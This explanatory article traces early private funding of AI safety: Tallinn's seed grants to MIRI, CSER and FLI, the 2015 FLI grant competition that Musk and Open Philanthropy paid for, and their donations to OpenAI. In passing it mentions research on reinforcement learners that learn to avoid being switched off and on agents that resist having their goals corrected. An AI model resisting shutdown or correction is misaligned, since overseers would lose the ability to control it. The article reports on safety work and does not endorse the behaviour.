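# Early funding of AI safety: Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy compared

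## The three funders and the field before 2015

AI safety is research on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, especially by pursuing goals its makers never intended. AI companies and some governments now fund this work, but in the field's first years much of the money came from private donors, notably Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, began making small gifts to very small institutes in 2009. Musk and Open Philanthropy both started funding the field in 2015. Musk gave partly in his own name and partly through his charity, the Musk Foundation. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that spends mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

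Around 2010 the usual phrase was "Friendly AI", which referred to machines far more intelligent than people. "Friendly" meant only that such a machine would not wipe out humanity while pursuing its goal. In a talk published by the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a self-driving car is programmed to get from A to B as fast as possible. Its passengers arrive sick, with the police in pursuit. Adding a speed limit hardly helps, because the car can still accelerate and brake violently. The fear was that a much more capable system would likewise ignore everything its programmers had forgotten to mention.

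Few academics were willing to work on AI safety. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tallinn in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, recalled that around 2010 such worries were too weird for a respectable computer science professor. Tallinn said in a phone call that he knew of only "2-5" research groups that cared about safety, depending on how one counted (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

Two of these organizations had substantial budgets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit called the Singularity Institute until 2013, took in $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had about $1 million for 2013, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The combined total of about $2.2 million overstates what they spent on AI safety, because FHI also worked on population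 ethics, human enhancement and other risks. More than 80 percent of FHI's money came from industry and academic funders, according to Beckstead's *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (2014), so it did not depend on wealthy individuals.

All three funders' money came from internet companies. Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and cashed in his shares after eBay bought the company in 2005. Musk's first large fortune came from the payment company PayPal. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traces Musk's alarm about AI to Bostrom's ideas and an early investment in DeepMind, a London AI company that Google later bought. Musk's first recorded large gift to the field was the $10 million he announced in January 2015. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook. He and his wife, Tuna, set up a foundation, Good Ventures, which joined with the charity evaluator GiveWell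 to create Open Philanthropy. Its staff came to AI through a general search for neglected causes, and it began funding the field in mid-2015.

### Tallinn and the Singularity Institute

Tallinn came to the subject by reading. He found the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist at the Singularity Institute, in "2007 or 2008", as he put it in the Future of Life Institute talk. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a profile from 2018, settles on 2007 and adds that he wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's essays in order of date, then spent most of a year on them. The two men met in March 2009 in a café in Millbrae, California, and talked for four hours. (Kahn has the DeepMind investment first awakening Tallinn's concern, as it did Musk's. That cannot be right, because Tallinn first approached DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in early 2011.)

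After the meeting, Tallinn wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000. He may have given to related causes earlier. Lifeboat Foundation's *2012 Guardian Award* (2012) lists him among the small charity's ten largest donors since 2007, but it gives no sums and was written to honour him.

The next gift on record is a matching offer from December 2010. Tallinn and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile software startup, pledged to match every donation to the institute until 20 January 2011, up to $125,000 between them, according to MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010). The public gave the full $125,000, and the match brought the total to $250,000 for the institute's running costs in 2011, according to MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011). That was a lot of money for an organisation with at most four resident researchers. Neither notice lists how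 much each man gave.

The other public figures are running totals. Popular Science reported that by 2018 Tallinn had given more than $600,000 on top of the first cheque. The April 2026 version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists him at $1,631,447, just ahead of the $1,627,000 from the foundation of Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who was already the institute's biggest donor when Tallinn met Yudkowsky. But MIRI's totals include "matching funds leveraged", so some of the $1.6 million may be other people's money. The list also has no breakdown by year, so it does not show how much Tallinn paid before 2015.

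Tallinn was betting on the institute's staff and on an argument in which he had failed to find a mistake, rather than paying for much finished research. In the 2011 call with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, he said that he knew only part of the institute's output, and that its main contribution so far was to have pointed out the problem. He vouched for the staff as a programmer who had talked with them at length. He thought they had enough money for what they were then doing, and wanted them to scale up the search for technical tools.

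### Seed money and the founding of CSER and FLI

This became Tallinn's method. In the *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, he described giving a modest first sum to capable people who wanted to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), then giving more if they stayed, grew and became productive. He had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects this way over about ten years. Most large funders cannot work like this. A research council expects a host university, a named team, a track record and a long application. Seed money supports a new institute before it can meet these requirements, when it has nobody to write the application.

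The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge is a detailed example of this process, because its manager described its finances frankly while it was still getting started. The idea for the centre began in a shared taxi in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011, when Tallinn told the philosopher Huw Price that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price recounts the conversation in CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*. He invited Tallinn to Cambridge and introduced him to the astronomer Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College, and the three founded the centre in 2012. Tallinn wanted the university's name as much as its researchers, because he had noticed that influential people judged the argument by who was making it. He later joked that CSER's main contribution was to have an answer ready for "existential risks? says who?"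 The centre also studies climate change, nuclear war and engineered diseases, which Tallinn described to Popular Science as "gateway drugs".

The founders announced CSER in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, published the following August. Tallinn's initial seed funding was £60,000, according to Beckstead's notes of April 2014. It covered part of the time of the manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, along with some travel, a little administration, a website and workshops. FHI estimated at the time that one researcher cost it at least £55,000 a year, or about £77,000 with travel and support, so the seed funding would have paid for roughly one researcher for one year. Popular Science later put Tallinn's initial outlay at "close to $200,000", about twice as much at the exchange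 rate of the day. That figure may include later payments, and £60,000 is the better guide to what CSER started with because it comes from the person who was managing the money.

Seventeen months after the launch, no research programme had begun. All three founders had other full-time jobs, and a large application to the European Research Council had narrowly failed. But the money had kept one competent manager working on the next applications. A further £24,000 let him move to Cambridge for four days a week, and CSER found private sponsors for workshops, grant-writing and fundraising. A foundation that normally paid half of a project's cost had shown interest, and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to count seed money and small donations towards the other half. Research grants came in 2015. By August 2016 the centre had grown from one researcher to eight, according to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential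 Risk Update* (2016).

It is hard to say how much of this was Tallinn's doing, but the introduction probably mattered more than the money. Rees and Price could have attracted a lot of support without the £60,000, and the later grants came from institutions with their own reasons for giving. But Price had heard arguments about existential risk many times before the taxi ride, and by Tallinn's account he took them seriously only when someone with a reputation in practical software did.

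In 2014 Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the Boston area, with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna. Its founders and other volunteers ran it without paid staff. In January 2015 FLI brought AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico, with organisational help from CSER and money from Tallinn (CSER, 2015). Neither the cost of the conference nor any founding gift from Tallinn to FLI is public.

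Tallinn was thus a founder of both institutes as well as a donor to them, and he advised several of the organisations he funded. He used no application form, and no panel compared his grantees with other candidates. This let him give money quickly, and it suited a field in which hardly anyone else was qualified to judge. It also meant that when he vouched for a group, he was often vouching for colleagues or for an institute he had founded.

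Musk and Tallinn were both early investors in DeepMind, and Musk advised CSER and FLI before he gave either a large sum. He attended the Puerto Rico conference and committed $10 million to FLI within days. None of Tallinn's payments from these years had a more visible result, although Musk already advised both institutes and might well have given without Tallinn's money.

### How Open Philanthropy chose the cause

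Open Philanthropy's founders had known Tallinn's case for years without accepting it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made the 2011 call to ask whether the Singularity Institute deserved support. He was joined on the call by Amodei, who later advised Open Philanthropy and then co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Karnofsky thought the work premature, like designing Facebook before the internet existed. He also doubted that a very intelligent program had to act on the world. It could work like Google Maps, which reports a route and leaves the driving to a person. Tallinn answered that such a program would be unstable in practice, because anyone could attach a simple second program that kept asking it questions and carried out the answers. Karnofsky also proposed a test of skill, arguing that a team with real insight into AI should be able to produce something it could sell along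 the way, such as better speech recognition. Tallinn compared this to demanding that the cure for a terminal disease also have some other use. He put the chance of death from an AI disaster in double digits, so he thought starting too early was a much smaller mistake than not starting. More fundamentally, Amodei suspected that the notion of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI was too vague to apply to whatever people would eventually build.

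Karnofsky and Tallinn did not come to agree. In remarks reproduced in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky concluded that they disagreed more about philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, than about computer science. In 2012 he published a long critique of the institute. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded that the complaints about its past competence were valid, and by 2015 Muehlhauser was working as a research analyst at GiveWell.

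By then Open Philanthropy was comparing possible causes by how much was at stake (importance), whether money could achieve anything at the time (tractability), and how much other funders left undone (neglectedness, which the staff discussed as "crowdedness"). In a March 2015 update, it named risks from AI as one of its priorities among global catastrophic risks.

To judge the cause's importance, the staff had set out to learn what mainstream computer scientists thought of arguments like those in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They paused this work when they heard of FLI's conference and sent two people there instead. Leading machine-learning researchers signed the open letter that came out of the conference, which persuaded the staff that many experts saw risks worth preparing for. GiveWell was more cautious in its fuller write-up that August, because its staff were not sure that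 the signatories had meant to endorse research on loss of control in particular. The staff thought such an endorsement would be a reason for concern, but so would signing without much thought, since it would mean that the people best placed to examine the danger were not examining it. The letter could hardly have counted against the cause on this reasoning, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

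The case for tractability was mostly a judgement that progress was plausible. Amodei and another adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, listed problems researchers could start on: getting algorithms to learn what people value, making their decisions easier to understand, and keeping them reliable when conditions change. GiveWell granted that the largest risks were probably decades away and that better-informed people might then redo all the early work. It still judged early work worthwhile, partly because a research field takes years to grow and partly because some risks might arrive sooner.

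AI safety passed the test of neglectedness most easily. The field was "relatively thin" and above all lacked people with substantial expertise in machine learning. MIRI's research relied heavily on mathematics, formal logic and philosophy. Tallinn had made much the same complaint in Puerto Rico, where he urged safety groups to write code and build formal models. GiveWell saw another gap in the study of deliberate misuse, such as the effect of advanced AI on the military balance between states, which MIRI and FHI had largely not studied.

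Open Philanthropy still ranked biosecurity first, and wanted to hire a full-time specialist for it. It put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. The staff thought AI might be the one risk more threatening than pandemics, but they were unsure there was enough to fund. Musk's $10 million was more than four times the combined yearly budgets of MIRI and FHI, and they could not yet tell which good projects it would leave unfunded. They decided to stay in close contact with FLI and watch where the money went.

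## The 2015 grant competition paid for by Musk and Open Philanthropy

The money Open Philanthropy was watching resulted from the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. Tallinn alone paid for the conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). FLI spent $2.9 million that year, 5 percent of it on conferences and most of that on Puerto Rico, so the meeting probably cost a little under $150,000. The 79 participants met for three days. Their open letter, which called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, had more than 8,600 signatures by the end of the year. They also drew up a list of research priorities, which FLI used as the basis for a grant competition.

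Musk announced his gift on 15 January. "I'm today committing $10M", he said in a statement that Siegel (2015) reprinted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. He said he was giving the money because so many leading AI researchers had called safety important. CSER wrote the same day that he had "provided" the money, but at that point he had only promised it. Most of it was to pay for technical research, and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and ethics.

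### The call for proposals and the winners

FLI soon invited researchers to apply for grants, with a panel to pick the winners. It offered about $6 million to universities and other nonprofits for projects of up to three years starting that September. Individuals and small teams could apply for project grants, and larger groups could apply to set up a centre for policy and forecasting. A university could take no more than 15 percent for overheads such as buildings and administration.

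Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, more than 17 times what FLI had to give. Sixteen reviewers worked on the competition. After a first round of review, FLI invited the better applicants to submit again, and a panel met in late June to choose among them. On 1 July FLI named 37 winning teams, about one applicant in eight, and said it planned to award them about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.

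Between the rounds, FLI emailed the finalists to urge them to keep their budgets low. It expected a much higher success rate for projects costing $250,000 than for those costing $500,000, and an even higher rate for those costing $100,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy's original write-up of its part in the competition, reproduces the email. The forecast was accurate, as no team received more than $342,727 apart from one large centre grant, and the median award was $125,000.

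The centre grant was $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the total. It went to Bostrom at Oxford for a research centre on AI policy, which FHI and CSER were to run together (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). Tallinn had helped found CSER and FLI, and Musk advised both.

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley won the largest ordinary project grant, for work on getting machines to learn what people value. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 for work on the same task. Programs that infer people's wishes from their behaviour usually assume people always choose what is best for them, so they might conclude that a student who puts off revising does not care about the exam. Evans wanted algorithms that allow for procrastination and other lapses, according to the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program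 launched*.

Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University received $200,000 for systems that detect situations their designers did not foresee, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000, partly to build simplified models of an agent that does not resist when its programmers correct its goals. Some winners worked outside computer science. Heather Roff at the University of Denver received $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" of a weapon would require, and Michael Webb at Stanford received $76,318 to study the move to an economy with advanced AI.

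The 37 awards on FLI's list add up to $6,704,830, about $400,000 less than FLI's stated total of $7.1 million. FLI lists every sum as "recommended", so some of the final grants may have been larger.

### Musk's conditions

FLI could spend no more than $6 million of Musk's money on the first round, and had to pay it out at $2 million a year for three years. This schedule caused problems because some of the best proposals were for only one or two years of work.

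To see why, suppose a fund has $300,000 and can spend at most $100,000 a year for three years. Every project starts in the first year. The panel picks project A, which needs $60,000 a year for three years, and project B, which needs $40,000 for one year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Project B | $40,000 | – | – | $40,000 |
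| Unused | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |

Project C also needs $40,000 for one year. The panel has to turn it down because no money is left for the first year, even though $80,000 will go unspent later. A second donor with no yearly limit could pay for C at once. The fund could also spread the short projects over three years. If B, C and a further project D each receive their $40,000 at about $13,300 a year, all four projects fit within the yearly limit and the fund spends its whole $300,000.

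Spreading a grant over several years suits some projects better than others. AI Impacts, a small forecasting project hosted by MIRI, won $49,310 for one year of work, which would hardly have paid anyone if spread over three. According to Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, the money was enough, with a small grant from FHI, for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

Open Philanthropy used both remedies. Its grant had no such yearly limit, and Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, reworked budgets so that shorter projects could draw on Musk's later money. He thought that about ten projects would have lost out in some way without this, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017).

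FLI issued its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants, which created another problem that Lempel could not fix. Some winners found it harder to plan their research and to get their universities to approve new staff when only the current year's money was certain.

### What Open Philanthropy added

Lempel and Amodei read the first-round applications while Open Philanthropy was still deciding whether to contribute, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it expected to recommend at least $1 million. It settled the exact sum at the panel's June meeting, where its staff focused on the proposals near the cut-off. A further $1,186,000 would cover all the proposals the panel considered strongest. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the award to August 2015, after FLI had announced the winners.

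Open Philanthropy considered the grant partly to fund extra projects. Its staff feared that good researchers who wrote a long application and got nothing would lose interest in AI safety, since this was the first call for proposals on the subject aimed at mainstream academics. The staff also wanted influence, and Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that a major reason for considering the grant was the hope that FLI would let a potential funder take a larger part in the competition.

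Amodei joined FLI's review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten advanced, and Open Philanthropy believed that they would have failed without him. Four of the ten won grants, the panel rejected another four, and the remaining two either withdrew or were rejected. Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that Amodei's presence had helped, but this is weak evidence because he was on the panel himself. The review also omits the number of finalists, so there is no way to tell whether four in ten was better than average.

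Lempel also passed on complaints from applicants to Open Philanthropy's advisers. Some applicants did not understand the rule on overheads. Others worried about who sat on the panel, or disliked the decision to reduce the average grant to fund more teams. FLI made most of the changes he requested to its communications.

Open Philanthropy praised FLI for the speed and quality of its work, but its main reservation concerned candour. Before the second round, FLI polled the reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many strong proposals it had received. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected from the estimate. GiveWell put this down to FLI's double role as a partner, which had reason to point out weak proposals, and a fundraiser, which had reason to make the whole set look good. FLI did hand over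 every proposal and all the panel's written reports, so Open Philanthropy could check for itself.

The other complaints were about haste. FLI had almost no paid staff and no public relations specialist, and it worked to a tight schedule without enough advice from people who had run such competitions in AI. Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. The pressure on budgets may have done more harm, because several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. The staff suspected that this was one reason deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 projects mentions deep networks in its title, Fuxin Li's $121,642 project at Georgia Tech on predicting when such a network will be wrong. Since deep learning is the basis of today's leading AI systems, this was probably the competition's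 most serious gap.

Open Philanthropy blamed itself for a misunderstanding over the press release, because it had expected more time to review the text but had not told FLI. It also decided that in any future competition it would ask researchers from the field to check the application process and the messages to applicants before they went out.

### The 2017 review

In April 2017, a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy published an assessment that tried to estimate what its grant had changed. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Dividing the $1,186,000 grant by eight gives about $148,000 a project, close to the average for all the awards other than the centre grant, so the figure of eight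 is plausible. But Open Philanthropy's staff had become less sure that these projects had depended on its grant. In 2015 they had thought it very unlikely that the competition would otherwise have paid for them. By 2017 they considered it plausible that FLI would have funded some of them by cutting other grants.

In the review, Daniel Dewey, by then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, also judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly, and unlikely to have happened without the competition. Dewey had not studied any of the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements.

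Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about many of the other grants. It probably would not have funded any of the six projects on policy and strategy, and thought some of them would have gone ahead anyway. Eight grants went to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They might well have done similar work without FLI. Two more went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to its summer programme. Open Philanthropy liked these and had since funded both itself. The categories described so far cover at most 29 of the 37 awards, and fewer if any overlap.

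The staff relied on FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops to judge the competition's wider effect. The workshop count is generous, because it includes events that winners only attended. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists 15 workshops funded by the grants themselves. Its list of publications includes a MIRI working paper and an FHI technical report, so the count of peer-reviewed papers may be generous too. The winners produced another 33 papers in 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018).

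Open Philanthropy's staff had become more worried that researchers were describing work they would have done anyway as AI safety, without trying to solve new problems in controlling AI or making it reliable. This was their biggest doubt, and counting papers cannot settle it. Two papers on FLI's list show how hard it is to check. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, came out of FHI's grant and is plainly safety research. A machine that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid being switched off, and the paper describes a way of training it so that interruptions do not affect what it learns. Another paper, from a team at Stanford, is about using hash functions, a mathematical tool, in statistical inference. Better guarantees of accuracy could make autonomous systems more dependable, but the list does not show whether the team would have written the same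 paper without the grant.

The small size of the grants added to the doubt, because they could more easily support part of a researcher's existing programme than start a new one. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. Its staff were "somewhat surprised" by this in 2017, although their own 2015 write-up had described how FLI pushed budgets down.

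The competition may have had some influence beyond the 37 teams. Steinhardt, the Open Philanthropy adviser, ran a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2016 with support from the grant, and the staff thought the workshop had helped the field. Russell persuaded the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, to include similar language in one of its calls. But an official there had contacted him partly because of the open letter, which came before the competition and cost far less. The staff also wondered whether the competition had encouraged a military research programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, but they had no specific evidence.

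Open Philanthropy was poorly placed to evaluate the competition independently. It had paid for part of the competition, put an adviser on the panel and helped to rewrite the budgets. Dewey, who assessed the competition in 2017, had helped FLI run it while he was a research fellow at FHI, which won the largest award. FLI's staff read both of Open Philanthropy's write-ups before publication.

There were also personal ties, which GiveWell disclosed in 2015. Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to fund the competition, had worked at FHI and was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which submitted two proposals. MIRI also submitted two, and its director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy.

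Some of the review's findings are easier to trust because they were unflattering to its writers. They thought their grant had added little to the competition's general effect on the field, since the competition would have gone ahead without them. Lempel believed taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time. The favourable verdicts on individual projects are weaker because they rest partly on the winners' own reports. The review also didn't compare the winners with the applicants FLI turned down, so it can show that most of the projects it checked made progress, but not how much safety research the money caused.

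### Where the $10 million came from and where it went

FLI's notice of the gift, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), names Musk but not his foundation. The Musk Foundation could not have paid $10 million in 2015. It had $40,121 in the bank in 2014, according to Deccan Herald's *Elon Musk has a giant charity. Its money stays close to home*. In *All the causes Elon Musk's foundation has donated money to since 2002*, Coren (2020) calculated from the foundation's tax filings that it gave away an average of $493,801 a year from 2002 to 2015. That comes to about $6.9 million from its founding through 2015.

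The later instalments are harder to attribute. Musk gave the foundation 1.2 million Tesla shares in 2016, and it then put $50 million into donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives up ownership of the money but can advise on where it should go. Such a fund can pass money on without naming the donor, so some of the foundation's money could have reached FLI this way, but no public record shows whether it did.

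FLI's own grantmaking also ran through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which probably explains why FLI "recommended" its awards. FLI's tax returns, in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, list contributions of $2.1 million to $3.3 million a year from 2015 to 2018, a total of $10.4 million from all donors. They show no single receipt of $10 million, and the steady yearly sums are consistent with a gift paid in instalments. The returns may not cover everything. FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015, but its return for that year lists only $1.7 million in expenses, so the fund may have paid some winners directly.

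When FLI announced the 37 winners, it planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on whichever areas turned out to be most promising. In December 2017 it opened a second competition, this time on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across all kinds of intellectual work. Fewer teams applied than in 2015, and a smaller share of them won. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for a total of $47 million, and ten of them, about one in 18, shared $2 million. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received $276,000 for a programme on AI governance, and Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University received the same amount for a mathematical study of how to control a very general AI. Evans won again, with $225,000 for research on breaking hard questions into smaller ones that people can check.

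Conn (2018) reports in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that both rounds were part of the original $10 million. Together they account for at most $8 million of it. The sums paid by the end of 2018 were probably a little lower. FLI's annual reports imply that it had spent about $8.2 million on AI research and grants since 2015, and $1,186,000 of the money available for this had come from Open Philanthropy. That leaves about $7 million that could have been Musk's.

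The last $2 million of the pledge does not appear in any published list of awards. FLI spent about $1.7 million in total in 2019 and 2020, so it did not run a $2 million third round through its own accounts in those years. Musk may have paid the money later or for other purposes, or not at all. The Musk Foundation gave FLI $4 million in 2021, but Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022), which reported the gift, does not connect it with the 2015 pledge.

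## Donations to OpenAI from Musk and Open Philanthropy

In December 2015, five months after FLI named its 37 winners, Musk helped to found OpenAI, which went on to receive several times as much of his money as FLI. It began as a nonprofit laboratory, with Musk and Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, as co-chairs. Most of FLI's winners studied how to make AI safe, whereas OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence. Its founders had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop the technology, and agreed to treat safety as "a first-class requirement". These details come from FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal judge's ruling in the lawsuit Musk later brought against OpenAI.

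### How much Musk gave

At its launch OpenAI announced that its backers had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. The backers included Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. In an email from November 2015, which OpenAI published in 2024, Musk told them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

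Citing its tax filings, OpenAI (2025) told the court that it received about $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020, or 13 percent of the announced sum. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, OpenAI's lawyers argued at the 2026 trial that Musk had never delivered a promised $1 billion. That overstates his offer in the email, which was to make up a shortfall in a joint commitment.

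Musk and OpenAI have given several totals for his own share:

| Date | Who gave the figure | Musk's total |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk, on Twitter | about $100 million |
| May 2023 | Musk, in a CNBC interview | about $50 million |
| March 2024 | OpenAI, in a public statement | less than $45 million |
| 2024 | Musk, in his lawsuit | $44 million |
| January 2026 | The judge, in her order | about $38 million |

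The $100 million figure cannot be right. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI another $30 million in these years, so if it were, all the other donors together would have given only about $3 million. The $50 million figure is Musk's own rough estimate, and he told CNBC he was not sure of the exact number.

The last three figures are closer together. OpenAI also said in its 2024 statement that other donors gave more than $90 million. Subtracting that from $133.2 million leaves less than about $43 million for Musk, slightly below the total in his lawsuit. The judge's $38 million is the best figure available, because she drew it from evidence about the payments and treated it as undisputed. Nobody has published an explanation for the $6 million gap between her figure and the lawsuit's. Musk also claimed noncash contributions, which OpenAI addressed separately in its motion, so the lawsuit's total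 may include some of these.

By the judge's figure, Musk supplied about 29 percent of all the donations OpenAI received through 2020. She described two kinds of payment: $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017" and $12.7 million for office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. The remaining $25.3 million is enough for about five quarterly payments, not the eight needed to cover both years, so he paid the full rate for little more than a year. Rent made up a third of his giving, and he paid most of it, just under $10 million, after he left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

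### The route the money took

All of this money went from Musk to OpenAI through intermediaries. OpenAI did not have tax-exempt status at first, so it asked him to donate to its fiscal sponsor, YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that accepts donations for a project still waiting for its own exemption. Before Musk gave anything, YC.org assured him that it could pass the money on. Once OpenAI had its exemption, he switched to giving through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity.

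The judge attributed the whole $38 million to Musk, but at least some of it probably came from the Musk Foundation. The foundation's filings for 2016 list $10 million to YC.org and $37.8 million to Vanguard Charitable. The $10 million equals two quarterly payments and fits the period when YC.org was collecting donations for OpenAI.

The second sum nearly equals Musk's total donations to OpenAI, but this must be a coincidence. If the $10 million reached OpenAI through YC.org, then at most $28 million came through donor-advised funds, and part of that came from Fidelity. At least $9.8 million of the foundation's money at Vanguard therefore stayed there or went to other charities. The foundation's filings trace the money only as far as Vanguard, so they do not show how much of the $38 million was the foundation's and how much was Musk's own.

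A person who gives to a donor-advised fund gets the tax deduction immediately, even if the money reaches a working charity years later. A private foundation gets no such deduction, but it can count a payment into a donor-advised fund towards the minimum amount it must distribute each year.

In exchange, Musk gave up legal control of the money. His agreements with Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org made his contributions irrevocable, and a donor-advised fund has no legal duty to follow its donor's advice. Still, neither side in the lawsuit could name a payment to OpenAI that Musk had requested but an intermediary had not made.

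### Why the quarterly payments stopped

During 2017 OpenAI's founders came to believe that donations would never pay for the computing power and staff they needed. Brockman, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, leaned towards setting up a for-profit affiliate. On 20 September Musk told them by email that they could either leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding it "until you have made a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a startup.

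Musk later testified that he had begun to suspect that he was "being swindled" and that his co-founders really wanted a closed company run for maximum profit. By his account, he stopped the quarterly payments to protect a charity.

In its 2024 statement, OpenAI wrote that Musk had wanted a majority of the shares in any for-profit company, control of its board and the post of chief executive. It added that he withheld money during the negotiations and that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries. In February 2018 Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve "as its cash cow". At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had quit when he, in AI Law Wiki's words, "didn't get his way".

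Brockman's private notes, which the judge quoted at length, support parts of both accounts. In September 2017 he called the dispute "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and complained that Musk's terms would hurt the other founders financially and take away their ability to choose. This fits OpenAI's claim that Musk was demanding control. But in November Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they turned it into a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a social purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". By then he and Altman had assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit.

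So Musk's suspicions had some basis, but they do not fully explain what he did with his money. Altman gave him an assurance the day after his email, but the $5 million payments did not resume. Musk kept paying the rent, however, and when he resigned from the board he agreed to keep donating and advising. He made his last payment on 14 September 2020, eighteen months after OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary. The Tesla proposal also makes it harder to believe that he objected to commercial backing as such.

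### Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat

In March 2017, six months before Musk's email, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. The commitment was about 25 times what Open Philanthropy had put into FLI's competition, and it equals 23 percent of OpenAI's donations from 2016 to 2020. Together, Musk and Open Philanthropy provided about half of what OpenAI raised as a charity.

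The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on making its systems more capable as well as safer. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance.

In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy said that OpenAI had first approached it for money for safety research, and that it had proposed this partnership in response. Its staff thought OpenAI was likely to become extremely important, with much more influence over how AI developed than groups that only studied the risks. They wanted to take part in its safety decisions while it was still small. They also hoped to follow progress in AI more closely and to let their technical advisers spend time at the laboratory. They wrote that the case for the grant depended more on these benefits than on the research the money would pay for.

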